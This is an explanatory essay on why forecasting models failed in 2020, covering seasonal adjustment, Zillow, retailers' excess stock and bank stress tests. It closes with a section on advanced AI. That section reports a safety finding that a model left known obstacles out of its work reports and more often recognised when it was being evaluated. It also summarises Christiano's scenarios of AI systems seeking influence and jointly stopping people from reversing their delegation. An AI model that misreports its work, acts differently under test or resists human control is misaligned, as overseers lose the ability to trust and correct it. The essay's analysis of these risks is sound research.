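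Leaving out the worst months is a sensible remedy for a firm without an econometrician, provided someone widens the forecast ranges while the crisis lasts. Automatic outlier detection suits a firm with thousands of series better, since nobody has to choose the dates to exclude from each one.

### Official statistics and forecasting software

Statistical offices had to decide what to do with 2020 data even sooner. They publish seasonally adjusted figures, using software that learns the usual pattern of the year from past data and removes it. In New Zealand, the standard program attributed too much of the lockdown shock to seasonal effects and the trend, according to Scoop's notice *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*. Without a correction, the program would also have revised its estimates of the seasonal pattern in earlier years.

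On 26 March 2020, before most figures for that month existed, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, issued its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis*. The guidance distinguishes an additive outlier, which affects a single period, from a transitory change, which fades, and a level shift, which lasts. Eurostat told national offices to treat the first crisis month as at least an additive outlier and to reconsider the type as more data arrived. It also told them not to treat the shock as seasonal, because that would imply a similar outbreak every spring, and to warn users that adjusted figures might change significantly for many quarters.

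American unemployment claims show what can happen when the method stays the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the seasonal factors for the weekly count of new claims. Before the pandemic it used the first of these two formulas:

multiplicative: adjusted claims = actual claims ÷ seasonal factor

additive: adjusted claims = actual claims − seasonal amount

Suppose unemployment claims in late August are normally 80% of their yearly average, so that 200,000 actual claims become 250,000 after seasonal adjustment. A multiplicative adjustment divides by 0.8, and an additive one adds 50,000. In the week ending 29 August 2020 there were 833,352 actual claims, which the multiplicative method turns into 1.04 million and the additive method into 883,000. The multiplicative method assumes that the seasonal dip grows in proportion to the total, but mass layoffs caused by a lockdown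 don't follow the usual August pattern.

The Labor Department switched to the additive method in its 3 September 2020 release, according to Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data* (2020). The published number of unemployment claims fell from 1.011 million to 881,000 in one week. Haver Analytics, a data company, calculated that claims had risen to 883,000 using a consistent method. A forecasting model that used the published series as an input would have received a false drop of 130,000 claims.

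The correction came almost six months after the shock. Evans and Doherty explain in *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* that the BLS projects seasonal factors in advance, so it couldn't change them immediately. Patrick Carey, a BLS official, told MNI for *US Job Data Gap May Shrink on Claims Adjustment* that the change would align claims with the methods the agency had used since March for other labour statistics, including the unemployment rate.

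The BLS later went back to multiplicative factors for normal times. According to its guide *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims* (last modified in March 2025), the additive figures for the weeks from 21 March 2020 to 19 June 2021 will not change. Evans and Doherty report that some early pandemic changes looked like level shifts but proved temporary, so the agency replaced them with outliers that fade or last one week. Otherwise they could have distorted the adjusted figures in later years.

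Prophet, a free forecasting program from Facebook, has the same weakness in its default settings. *Handling Shocks*, a page in its user guide, shows the program fitting its trend line to the dips and rebounds of lockdown and then allowing for equally large swings in the future. In the guide's example, this produced a fairly optimistic forecast of the recovery in foot traffic in 2022. The guide recommends entering each lockdown as a one-off holiday, which works as an indicator variable. The program then estimates a separate effect for those days and leaves it out of the forecast, because no future lockdowns are on the calendar. This method still assumes that people went back to normal when the lockdown ended, so the user has to handle any slower recovery separately.

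The Federal Reserve Bank of New York took much longer to repair its Staff Nowcast, a weekly estimate of current economic growth. It suspended publication in September 2021, citing pandemic volatility in the data, and resumed two years later with a rebuilt model that allows for changing volatility and outliers. A shop could not stop forecasting for that long while it looked for a better method.

### Overpriced houses and overfull warehouses

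In two expensive failures during the recovery that are often blamed on forecasts, managers also decided how much to risk on the forecast.

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes, renovated them and resold them, relying on its own forecasts of the resale price. In November 2021 it announced it would close this business and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter alone. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told shareholders that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

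The loss from a bad forecast depends on the size of the error and on the decision about how many homes to buy. Suppose a company buys a $400,000 home and expects prices to keep rising by 1.5% a month for the four months until it sells. If growth slows to 0.5%, model error leaves the company with about $16,500 less than it expected, or 4% of the purchase price. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. The same error on every purchase would total about $160 million, compared with about $50 million if Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold.

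Zillow's managers chose how many homes to buy, and they chose to keep buying while renovations fell behind and homes took longer to resell. Shareholders who sued Zillow also alleged that managers had raised offers above its algorithm's prices to buy more homes. Zillow's rival Opendoor stayed in the business, though it lost heavily when the housing market turned in 2022. Zillow has not published how its models treated the 2020 data, so outsiders can't tell whether treating it differently would have avoided Zillow's loss.

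After the empty shelves of 2020, retailers had too much stock in the spring of 2022. The American chain Target held 43% more stock by value than a year earlier, although its sales had grown by only about 4%. Walmart's stock was up by about a third. Customers who had bought televisions and garden furniture during the pandemic were spending more on travel, and on food and fuel as prices rose. In June Target said it would cut prices and cancel orders to clear the excess, at a heavy cost to its profits.

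In Eurostat's terms, a forecaster who extended the sales of 2020 and 2021 had mistaken a transitory change for a level shift. The longer the lead time, the more unsold stock that mistake leaves. If a retailer expects to sell 1,000 garden sets a month and sells 800, it has 400 too many after two months and 1,200 after six. Retailers had also ordered earlier and in larger quantities because ports were congested and they feared running out again. Some of the goods then arrived after the season they were meant for. The retailers' accounts give the value of the stock but not the forecasts behind the orders, so they don't show how much of the excess came from forecast errors, precautionary orders or late arrivals.

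### The pandemic years in 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, a five-year training window no longer includes the spring of 2020, but a ten-year window will include it until 2030. A longer history reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If 118 of 120 monthly errors are about 2 units and the other two are 50, the root-mean-square error is 6.8 units, more than three times the usual error.

Economists still handle the period separately. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) describes a model that estimates its main relations on data to the end of 2019. The model adds a COVID factor for 2020 and 2021 and adapts the rescaling method to quarterly data. This approach combines an indicator with down-weighting and assumes that the pre-2020 relations still hold.

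The same problem affects the choice between models. If an analyst ranks two models by average squared error over a test period that includes 2020, a few months decide the ranking, and the top model may rank first only because its forecasts happened to be pessimistic in those months. Schorfheide and Song therefore advised judging the first months of the pandemic separately. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) similarly reports results for 2020 and 2021 separately from those for normal times and the financial crisis.

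Pretrained time-series models make the question harder because the developer has already decided what to do with 2020 in the training data. Companies such as Google and Amazon train these models on large collections of series from many fields, and a user can then forecast a new series without fitting anything. The user controls only the recent history given to the model, and can still mark or replace the lockdown months there.

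The training data of Google's TimesFM, released in 2024, included Google search trends up to 2022 and Wikipedia page views up to 2023, so the model had learned from series that broke in March 2020. A back-test on that month therefore can't show how it handles a shock absent from its training data. A fair test would need a version trained only on data from before 2020, or a break that came after the training data ended.

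## Could the failures have been foreseen?

No back-test run in 2019 could have shown a firm how its models would behave in a lockdown, because no firm's records contained one. Bank of England staff similarly thought that economic data alone could not have forecast the downturn. WatersTechnology's *Investment Firms Turn to Alt Data as Historical Models Fail* reports that researchers considered the outbreak a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a rare and extreme event that nobody expects, and thought it had made historical models irrelevant.

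Earlier epidemics offered little to learn from. A specialist told Fortune (2020) in February that even SARS, the 2003 outbreak of a related virus, had not disrupted business for very long, so there were few studies of how much an epidemic adds to insurance claims for lost business. Even a retailer who knew in 2019 that a pandemic was coming would have had no way to work out that baking yeast would run short.

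The Bank's claim covers only what economic data "alone" could show. Such data can't reflect a virus before it arrives, but people had other sources of information.

### Warnings before 2020

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published *A World at Risk* (2019) in September 2019, about three months before the first known COVID-19 cases. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had set up the board after the West African Ebola outbreak. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, summarised the report in *A World at Risk* (2019), quoting the board's warning of a fast-moving airborne pandemic that could kill up to 80 million people. Cockburn's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions* (2019) adds that such a pandemic could wipe 5% from the global economy.

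Governments had also identified pandemics as a risk. In its 2017 National Risk Register, the British government put pandemic influenza in the highest class of impact. But it expected no more than about 100 deaths from a new infectious disease of any other kind, the category COVID-19 fell into.

In May 2018 the insurance broker Marsh launched PathogenRX, an epidemic insurance policy that businesses could tailor to particular expenses, places, diseases or times of year (Insurance Journal, 2018). The reinsurer Munich Re carried the risk. One possible trigger for a payout was an index from Metabiota, a company that models epidemics. According to InsuranceNewsNet, the index estimated public fear and the resulting changes in behaviour, and the first intended buyers were hotels, airports, cruise lines and theme parks. So at least one company was already selling a model of how an outbreak changes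 what customers do.

A Marsh executive says in Twin Cities Business' *Is Pandemic Insurance the Answer?* that nobody bought pandemic insurance because nobody thought the risk was worth the premiums. KVIA's *It's too late for this pandemic. But everyone wants insurance* says only that sales had been slow and that inquiries surged once the pandemic struck. In both accounts, very few managers acted on the warnings, but that doesn't prove they were careless, since a firm can believe in a risk and still find the price of insurance too high.

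Taleb rejects the label "black swan" for the pandemic. In The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan but a Portent of a More Fragile Global System*, he complains that people use the term as a cliché for any bad surprise, and the article calls the pandemic "wholly predictable". The Conversation reaches a similar view by applying Taleb's own criteria. The first is that the event must lie outside normal expectations, but infectious diseases have killed more people than wars or natural disasters, and experts had published warnings for years. It seems right that the pandemic was not a black swan. But Taleb's specific advice to governments, to "kill it in the egg", dates from January 2020, when the virus was already spreading in China, so it gave owners of forecasting models only about two months' notice.

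### The event, its effects, and readiness

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Taleb and the Monitoring Board discussed whether anyone could foresee a pandemic, while the Bank's staff and the investment researchers discussed whether anyone could foresee how it would change the data going into a model. A firm can also prepare for large shocks in general without foreseeing either. In a 2020 University of Miami article, a speaker named Kelly says that in business planning the question is often less "did I see this disaster coming" than whether the firm can withstand a range of uncertainties.

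The surge in demand for toilet paper is the strongest evidence against the view that the pandemic's effects were predictable. A Marsh fact sheet for retail and food companies, written to sell PathogenRX insurance, says that in past outbreaks some customers had stopped going to malls, restaurants and grocery stores. That was a good guide to malls and restaurants in 2020, but a grocer who relied on it would have cut orders for toilet paper shortly before demand tripled. Better evidence came in February 2020, when shoppers in Hong Kong emptied the shelves of toilet paper. A supermarket in London or Chicago then had about a month, enough time to place an extra order, but its own sales records would not yet have included a surge for a model to learn from.

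Yet a grocer could have tested for shortages without knowing which product would run short. Tripling demand for each product in a simulation, one at a time, would have emptied that product's shelf within two days. But in the earlier example, coping with panic buying and slower deliveries took more than six times the usual stock, and no grocer can hold that much of everything. The simulation could still have helped with decisions such as when to ration purchases and when a buyer should take over from the ordering system.

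It was easy to foresee that a pandemic would reduce airline bookings, but not by how much. At the worst point of SARS, in May 2003, the airline association IATA estimated that traffic on Asia-Pacific airlines was about a third below normal, and it recovered within months. An American airline that had planned for a similar drop would have expected about 65% of its usual passengers in April 2020, but the actual figure was about 4%. United turned its forecasts off, which required no foresight, though it can't have saved much while the planes were nearly empty.

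Lenders had planned for the possibility of a deep recession, and regulators made the largest ones test their finances against one every year. But they misjudged how a recession would affect repayment because they didn't account for extra benefits and payment pauses. These measures had some precedent, since American mortgage lenders had paused payments for borrowers after hurricanes. Those programmes were local, though, and a lender would have had to imagine one covering the whole country.

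### The recession that banks rehearsed

On 6 February 2020 the Federal Reserve published the "severely adverse" scenario for that year's stress test of large banks, described in its *Supervisory Scenarios* (2020). The Fed's rules called for unemployment to reach 10% in the scenario, the same as the peak after the 2008 crisis. By mid-March the Fed could see that worse was plausible, and in early April it wrote three harsher scenarios, which its *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) sets out.

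| | Scenario of February 2020 | Scenarios of April 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% in the third quarter of 2021 | 15.6% to 19.5% | 14.7% in April 2020, as first published |
| Fall in output | 8.5% | 10.0% to 13.8% | 9% to 10%, within two quarters |
| House prices | Down about 28% | Same fall | Rose |
| Loan losses over nine quarters | 6.3% of loans | 8.2% and 10.3% in the two milder cases for capital | About 0.8% |

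The last figure is approximate because it adds up the share of loans that all insured American banks wrote off, using Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation data, whereas the Fed's projections cover 33 large firms.

The February scenario understated the rise in unemployment and spread it over a year and a half, when the real rise took two months. Yet the loan losses projected from it were about eight times the actual losses. When the Fed wrote a worse recession into the scenario in April, the loss projections overshot by even more. One reason is that the April exercise left out relief payments, expanded unemployment benefits and the government's small-business loans, according to ABA Banking Journal (2020). The Fed warned in June that government action could produce an unusual relationship between the economy and credit losses, but it didn't say how large the effect might be. The scenarios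 weren't forecasts, so being too gloomy is not in itself a fault, but a bank that fed them into its loss models would have learned little about 2020.

The stress tests did leave banks with more capital, which absorbs a loss whatever its cause. In the February scenario, the banks' combined core capital never fell below 9.9% of their risk-weighted assets. In the worst April scenario, with a second wave of the virus, it fell to 7.7%, and a quarter of the banks fell to 4.8% or less, against a basic minimum of 4.5%. Money and Banking's *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress* (2020) concluded that eight of the 33 banks would drop below the minimum, which the published quartile doesn't quite establish. The same post argued that the Fed should have made banks build more capital during the boom, when high share prices made it cheap to raise. In December 2020, after a second test, the Fed called the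 banks a source of strength. But government relief had kept their losses so low that the year did not really test whether they had enough capital.

### What a sturdier model costs

A model built to cope with shocks might react faster, or rely on fewer of the fine patterns that help in normal times, so it predicts a little worse in most years. Suppose this costs a firm $1 million a year, and a shock would cost $30 million with the ordinary model and nothing with the sturdier one. The sturdier model is then worth having if shocks come more often than once in 30 years on average. It would avoid an average loss of $1.5 million a year if they came once in 20 years, but only $0.6 million if they came once in 50.

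The answer then depends on how often shocks come, and this depends on what a firm counts as a shock.

| What counts | Cases | Rate | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that closes shops across a country | 2020 | 1 in 103 years | $0.3 million |
| Any influenza or coronavirus pandemic | 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009, 2020 | 1 in 21 years | $1.5 million |
| A large shock to air travel since 2000 | 2001, 2008, 2020 | 1 in 7 years | $4.3 million |

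The wider categories make the sturdier model look better partly because the table assigns the same $30 million to every case. The 2009 influenza pandemic hardly changed how people shopped. If the four earlier pandemics would have cost a retailer nothing, its average saving from the sturdier model falls back to $0.3 million. An airline has a better reason to use the wider categories, since its demand fell in all three of its cases, though by very different amounts.

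Even the narrow category doesn't give a usable rate. A single case in 103 years is compatible with a true frequency of anywhere from once in 18 years to once in 4,000, so the record is too short to separate once in 20 years from once in 50. Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, calls the pandemic a good example of radical uncertainty, the kind that people can't sensibly express as a probability. If he is right, a firm can calculate how likely such an event would have to be to justify buying the sturdier model, but it can't establish whether the event is that likely.

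Managers' incentives also work against choosing the sturdier model, because its lower accuracy shows up in every quarterly report. If a shock comes once every 20 years on average, a manager who stays in the job for ten years has a 60% chance of never seeing the model's benefit, even though it was the right choice.

### Alarms, overrides and tested fallbacks

A cheaper approach is to keep the accurate model and prepare for its failure. The firm sets alarms on the model's inputs, decides who may override it and keeps a simple replacement that staff have practised using. If this costs $100,000 a year and saves $10 million of the $30 million in each shock, it breaks even at one shock every 100 years. The trade-off remains, but with a break-even point that low, a firm can accept the cost without settling how often shocks occur. The model also loses no accuracy in calm years, and the alarms catch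 software faults, which are much more common than pandemics.

The $10 million is an assumption, and the actual saving would vary with the model. For toilet paper, an alarm on the first day could have led to purchase limits on the second, which would have shared out the stock more fairly without adding to it. For airlines, most of the $30 million would have been lost anyway, because no forecast could bring the passengers back. For loans, the alarm might never have sounded, because credit files listed people in forbearance as up to date on their payments.

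Fallbacks also have to work under pressure. California's freeze on benefit cards did not, because the state had no plan for restarting honest claimants' payments. Firms can find such gaps only by rehearsing, which is the inexpensive preparation they are most likely to skip. Too many false alarms also weaken a fallback, because staff learn to ignore the alarms.

### What supervisors told banks to do

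American bank supervisors had recommended much of this nine years before the pandemic. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, told banks to test models in conditions "outside the range of ordinary expectations" and with extreme inputs. They also told banks to set limits on a model's use and track whether staff who overrode it did better than the model. The supervisors pointed out that several models could go wrong together if they shared assumptions or data, as many did in 2020.

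It is hard to tell how much the guidance helped. The Bank of England's survey covered banks operating in Britain, most of them outside the American rules, and had no comparison group. The recommended test with extreme inputs would probably have missed the main problem with loan models. In the earlier example of card loans, higher unemployment correctly produces a higher reserve, so a tester would have passed the model. Only a scenario that combined mass unemployment with payment relief could have exposed the error. The supervisors anticipated a different failure more exactly, warning that choosing an extreme point on a modelled distribution is not cautious if the distribution itself is wrong, which fairly describes banks' value-at-risk estimates in March 2020.

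The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, citing fifteen years of supervisory experience. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still recommends monitoring and allows manual adjustments when a model deteriorates. It no longer mentions scenarios outside ordinary expectations, extreme inputs or the tracking of overrides, and it doesn't mention the pandemic. Banks can still consider such scenarios and inputs and track overrides, but the supervisors say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

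The lighter text may suit a small bank with a few simple models, but it is an odd lesson to draw from 2020. A bank that tests only on past data, however carefully, is relying on the next shock to resemble one it has already recorded.

### Firms that had been through a shock before

The available evidence is mixed on whether firms with data from an earlier shock did better in 2020. Kündig and Sigrist's mortgage models were trained on data from the 2008 crisis and still got worse in 2020, but the two shocks had different causes. Italian data on the same shock helped French electricity forecasters, though only briefly.

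Airlines and shops in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan had lived through SARS, but comparing their forecasts with those of firms elsewhere would not be a fair test of whether that experience helped. An airline system that keeps a year or two of departures had dropped 2003 from its records long before 2020, so any advantage would have come from managers who remembered what to do. Taiwan also kept its 2020 outbreak very small and its shops open, so a Taiwanese retailer whose forecasts held up that spring may have benefited from the government's experience of SARS rather than its own. A fairer test would compare forecast errors from the same weeks for firms in the same city, some founded before 2003 and some after.

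## What 2020 suggests about advanced AI in unprecedented conditions

Some of the work that firms gave to separate prediction models in 2020 now goes to general-purpose AI systems. The best known are large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text and which then carry out tasks that users describe in words. The failures of 2020 might be a warning about these systems too. The argument runs:

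1. A system that learns from the past fails when the present is unlike the past.
2. Advanced AI learns from the past.
3. So advanced AI may fail in a crisis, when people need it most.

The argument holds only if "learns from the past" means much the same for a language model as for a stock-ordering model.

### How far the 2020 record goes

Many prediction models got worse in 2020, but by very different amounts. The airline's model for selling extras ended up no better than chance, while the Michigan infection model ranked patients about as well as before. In France, daily updates to an electricity model removed much of its extra error. These cases therefore support a narrower claim than the argument requires. A model loses accuracy when a relation it relies on changes, and the loss lasts until new outcomes arrive and the model is updated with them.

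The models also didn't always fail when people needed them most. Grocers badly needed good forecasts in March 2020, but an airline with nearly empty planes lost little by switching its forecasts off. Banks that had overestimated their loan losses released the extra reserves a year later.

Some theorists think that larger models and more data can't remove the problem. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that machine-learning systems stay exposed to rare, high-risk events whatever their capacity. Researchers usually attribute such events to a changing environment. The paper contends that they can also arise in a stable one, when people misjudge both how likely a situation is and how good or bad its result would be. *Position* (2025) presents a related theorem about policies, or rules for choosing actions. If the designers' model of the world treats some possible disasters as impossible,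 a policy's value in that model differs from its value in the real world, and further training on known data doesn't close the gap.

Suppose a trading rule earns $100 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $50,000 on the other. It earns about $50 a day on average. Designers who treat the loss as impossible expect $100, and ten more years of records without such a loss won't change their estimate.

The theorem is valid, but its relevance depends on the assumption that the disaster stays "impossible" in the model. That assumption held for a model trained on a supermarket's sales records in 2019, but it less clearly holds for a system trained on accounts of epidemics, bank runs and wars.

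### What broad training changes

In March 2020, an inventory model used the weekday, the price and recent sales, but had no input for the news that schools had closed. A user can give a language model that news in a sentence, and a system with web search can find it. When the meaning of "mask" changed on Etsy in one morning, a language model given that morning's headlines could plausibly have ranked cloth masks above Halloween ones without waiting for new clicks. Many of the 2020 failures began because models lacked widely known information, which is the strongest reason to doubt the analogy between those models and advanced AI.

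Even so, a model's broad knowledge comes from the past. In February 2020, a language model could have drawn on accounts of SARS and other outbreaks, but forecasts based on them would have underestimated the coming fall in air travel and been wrong about the direction of grocery sales.

Pretrained forecasters resemble the prediction models used in 2020. According to *t₀* (2026), a report on one such forecaster, the best of them now beat models that analysts have tuned to one data set. Most, however, take a single series as their only input. Given only a shop's daily sales, one of these would have had no more warning of a lockdown than the shop's old model. The forecaster described in *t₀* also accepts outside inputs, and its developers say its largest advantage over rivals came on tasks that included them.

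*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that pretrained forecasters help most when conditions change quickly or data are scarce, because they can be used without waiting for new data. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) examined scarcity by comparing six pretrained forecasters with four classical methods across 8,100 runs on 30 data sets, varying how much history the methods could train on. On seasonal data sets with fewer than 700 training points, an unadjusted pretrained model was the only winning or viable choice when less than 20% of the history was available. As the history grew, classical methods overtook it on half of those data sets.

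The result is encouraging because a firm a few weeks into lockdown also had a short usable history. But the experiment varied the length of the history and did not test the effect of a recent break in the series. A pretrained model given two years of normal sales followed by one week of panic buying still has to weigh one against the other, the same problem forecasters faced in 2020 when choosing a training window.

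*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing how a forecaster uses news. It covers models that infer from recent examples how an outside input affects the outcome, and it sets that input to future values the models have not seen. Suppose a shop has tried discounts of up to 20% and sold 20 more units for each ten percentage points. A forecaster asked about a 50% discount can at least extend the trend and predict 100 more units than at full price. A lockdown is harder because, if the lockdown input has been zero on every past day, the examples contain nothing about its effect, and any useful forecast has to rely on what the model learned elsewhere.

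### Testing a forecaster on a shock it has not seen

Most new models, like TimesFM, were trained on data that includes March 2020, so a fair test needs a later shock. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also treats testing on data from after the training cutoff as central to evaluating pretrained models.

A tester could use the American tariff announcement of April 2025 to see how a model whose training data end in 2024 forecasts during a shock. They would give the model the figures and news available each morning, record its forecasts, and compare their errors with its errors in calm months and with those of a simple method updated daily. They would also have to block web pages written after each forecast, since an article from May could reveal what happened in April. Even a careful test would cover only one shock, and good forecasts after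 the tariff announcement would be weak evidence that the model could forecast well in a pandemic.

### Unfamiliar games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly. The ARC Prize Foundation built it from small turn-based games and gives the player no instructions, so an AI system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people without preparation solved all 135 games. Each level is worth

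score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

so a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns 1%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that those two newer models still scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system would get that score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on 63% of the levels, weighted by value, and failing the rest.

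The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that this second harness is proprietary and closed to rivals. That objection is somewhat weaker now that other developers' models have come close. The table uses scores from ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November 2026. ARC-AGI-1 is an older test in which models infer a pattern from fixed examples.

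| Model, with its listing date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, October | 89.0% | 2.8% |

ARC Prize doesn't specify in this list which harness produced each score. GPT-6's entry matches its higher result, so the top three rows probably aren't comparable with the 62.7%, and the harness may also explain part of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

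The gains are large enough to show that AI systems can do more than repeat what they have seen, but they don't extend to every system. Inkling 2 Small is almost as good as the leaders at the older puzzles but can do almost nothing in the new games. A firm that makes millions of small decisions a day has reason to choose a cheap model, and the leaders' scores would then be a poor guide to how well that model handles new situations. Preparing a system for a known task also doesn't help much with unfamiliar ones. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

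ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. March 2020 was also harder than these games in ways that matter for prediction models. The player of a new game knows from the start that it is new, sees the result of each move at once, and can experiment with little at stake. In 2020, many inputs looked normal, loan outcomes took two years to appear, and a grocer who tested a triple order had to pay for it. The rules of a game also stay the same while the player learns them, whereas shoppers moved on from toilet paper to puzzles within weeks.

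### Errors that no accuracy figure records

Instacart could see the accuracy of its item-availability model fall from 93% to 61%. Advice from a language model often has no comparable measure. If an assistant drafts a memo that recommends doubling an order, a manager has to judge the reasoning, and in a crisis her experience is out of date too. However, a language model can warn that conditions look unusual and that its estimate may be worthless, which the inventory models of 2020 did not do.

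This advantage depends on the system reporting its difficulties. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That finding concerns ordinary tasks, and the size of the effect in a crisis is unknown.

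OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. That weakens testing, the main way to find such problems before a crisis, because a system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. A bank testing a loan model on an extreme scenario in 2019 did not have this problem.

### Many systems at once

One event broke many models in the spring of 2020, and this is the part of the record that transfers best to advanced AI. Independent errors partly cancel out. If a supplier sells to n equally large retailers, each with a typical forecast error of e, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, then

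typical error of the total = e × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

If ten retailers each have a typical error of 10%, their total is typically off by 3.2% when the errors are independent, 7.4% when the correlation between them is 0.5, and 10% when all ten use the same forecast. Retailers that buy the same AI system would have more closely correlated errors, and so might those whose systems search the same news reports.

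The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai point out that every AI safety technique may fail under some conditions, so combining several helps only to the extent that they don't fail together. Suppose a firm has three checks on its AI system, each of which misses 10% of serious errors. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose each check misses 90% of errors in the 5% of cases that arise in unprecedented conditions, and 5.8% in the rest, with misses independent within each group. Each check still misses 10% overall, but all three fail together in 3.7% of cases, 37 times as often. A firm that had tested the checks only in ordinary conditions would have expected a joint failure about once in 5,000 cases.

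In finance, firms can also make each other's problems worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI could either stabilise the financial system or add to its risks, depending on the severity of the shock, the objectives people give the systems, and strategic complementarities, where one firm's action makes the same action more attractive to others. In a bank run, for instance, each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw. Danielsson and Uthemann expect future crises to be more intense because AI responds to shocks so quickly. The banks' risk models tended to fail together in March 2020, but regulators had weeks to suspend the penalties, and they might not have that long with faster systems.

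The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), summarised by Regulation Tomorrow under the same title (2025), examines wider use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions and in financial markets, and the operational risks of relying on AI suppliers. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the criticism and was running simulations that would focus on herding, in which many firms act alike. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, the Bank's scenarios also cover how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy. The people who write such scenarios can still overlook important effects, as in 2020, when the Federal Reserve's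 scenarios missed how far payment relief would hold down loan losses.

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more extreme scenario, in which a shock such as a war or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to malfunction. Their errors worsen the disturbance and push more systems away from the conditions they were trained in, until people can no longer recover. The bullwhip effect resembles this chain on a small, harmless scale. But Christiano's systems fail partly because training has left some of them seeking influence for its own sake, and the events of 2020 provide no evidence about that.

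### Who takes over

Staff fixed many of the decisions that models got wrong in 2020. Etsy's managers sorted masks by hand, EDF's experts corrected load forecasts, and many airlines went back to forecasting manually. This depended on having enough people who still knew the work. Suppose a retailer cuts its buyers from 50 to five, and each can check 200 products a day. If panic buying hits 3,000 products, the old team could have checked them all in a morning, but the new one needs three days, and the toilet paper in the earlier example sold out in less than two.

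In the slide presentation *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) likewise argues that an exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too far, but institutions that depend on AI to function can't simply turn it off, and doing so might cause more disruption than the fault. United could turn off its forecasts in 2020 because its staff could set prices without them.

People are not a dependable fallback either. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) cites the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as evidence that even groups of humans have great difficulty with rare, extreme events, and concludes that AI systems will need to be more robust than humans. It predicts even more extreme events in future, because AI systems will work in larger and more connected environments. So a firm might come through a crisis better if it replaced its buyers with an AI system that adapts well. We can't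 test this against 2020, because no model then could do the buyers' whole job. But 2020 does show that a firm needs a way to work without its model until it knows that the model has adapted.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano describes a more severe loss of fallback. He argues that once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems together could stop them from reversing the change. The models of 2020 provide no evidence for this last claim, because none of them could act to keep itself running.
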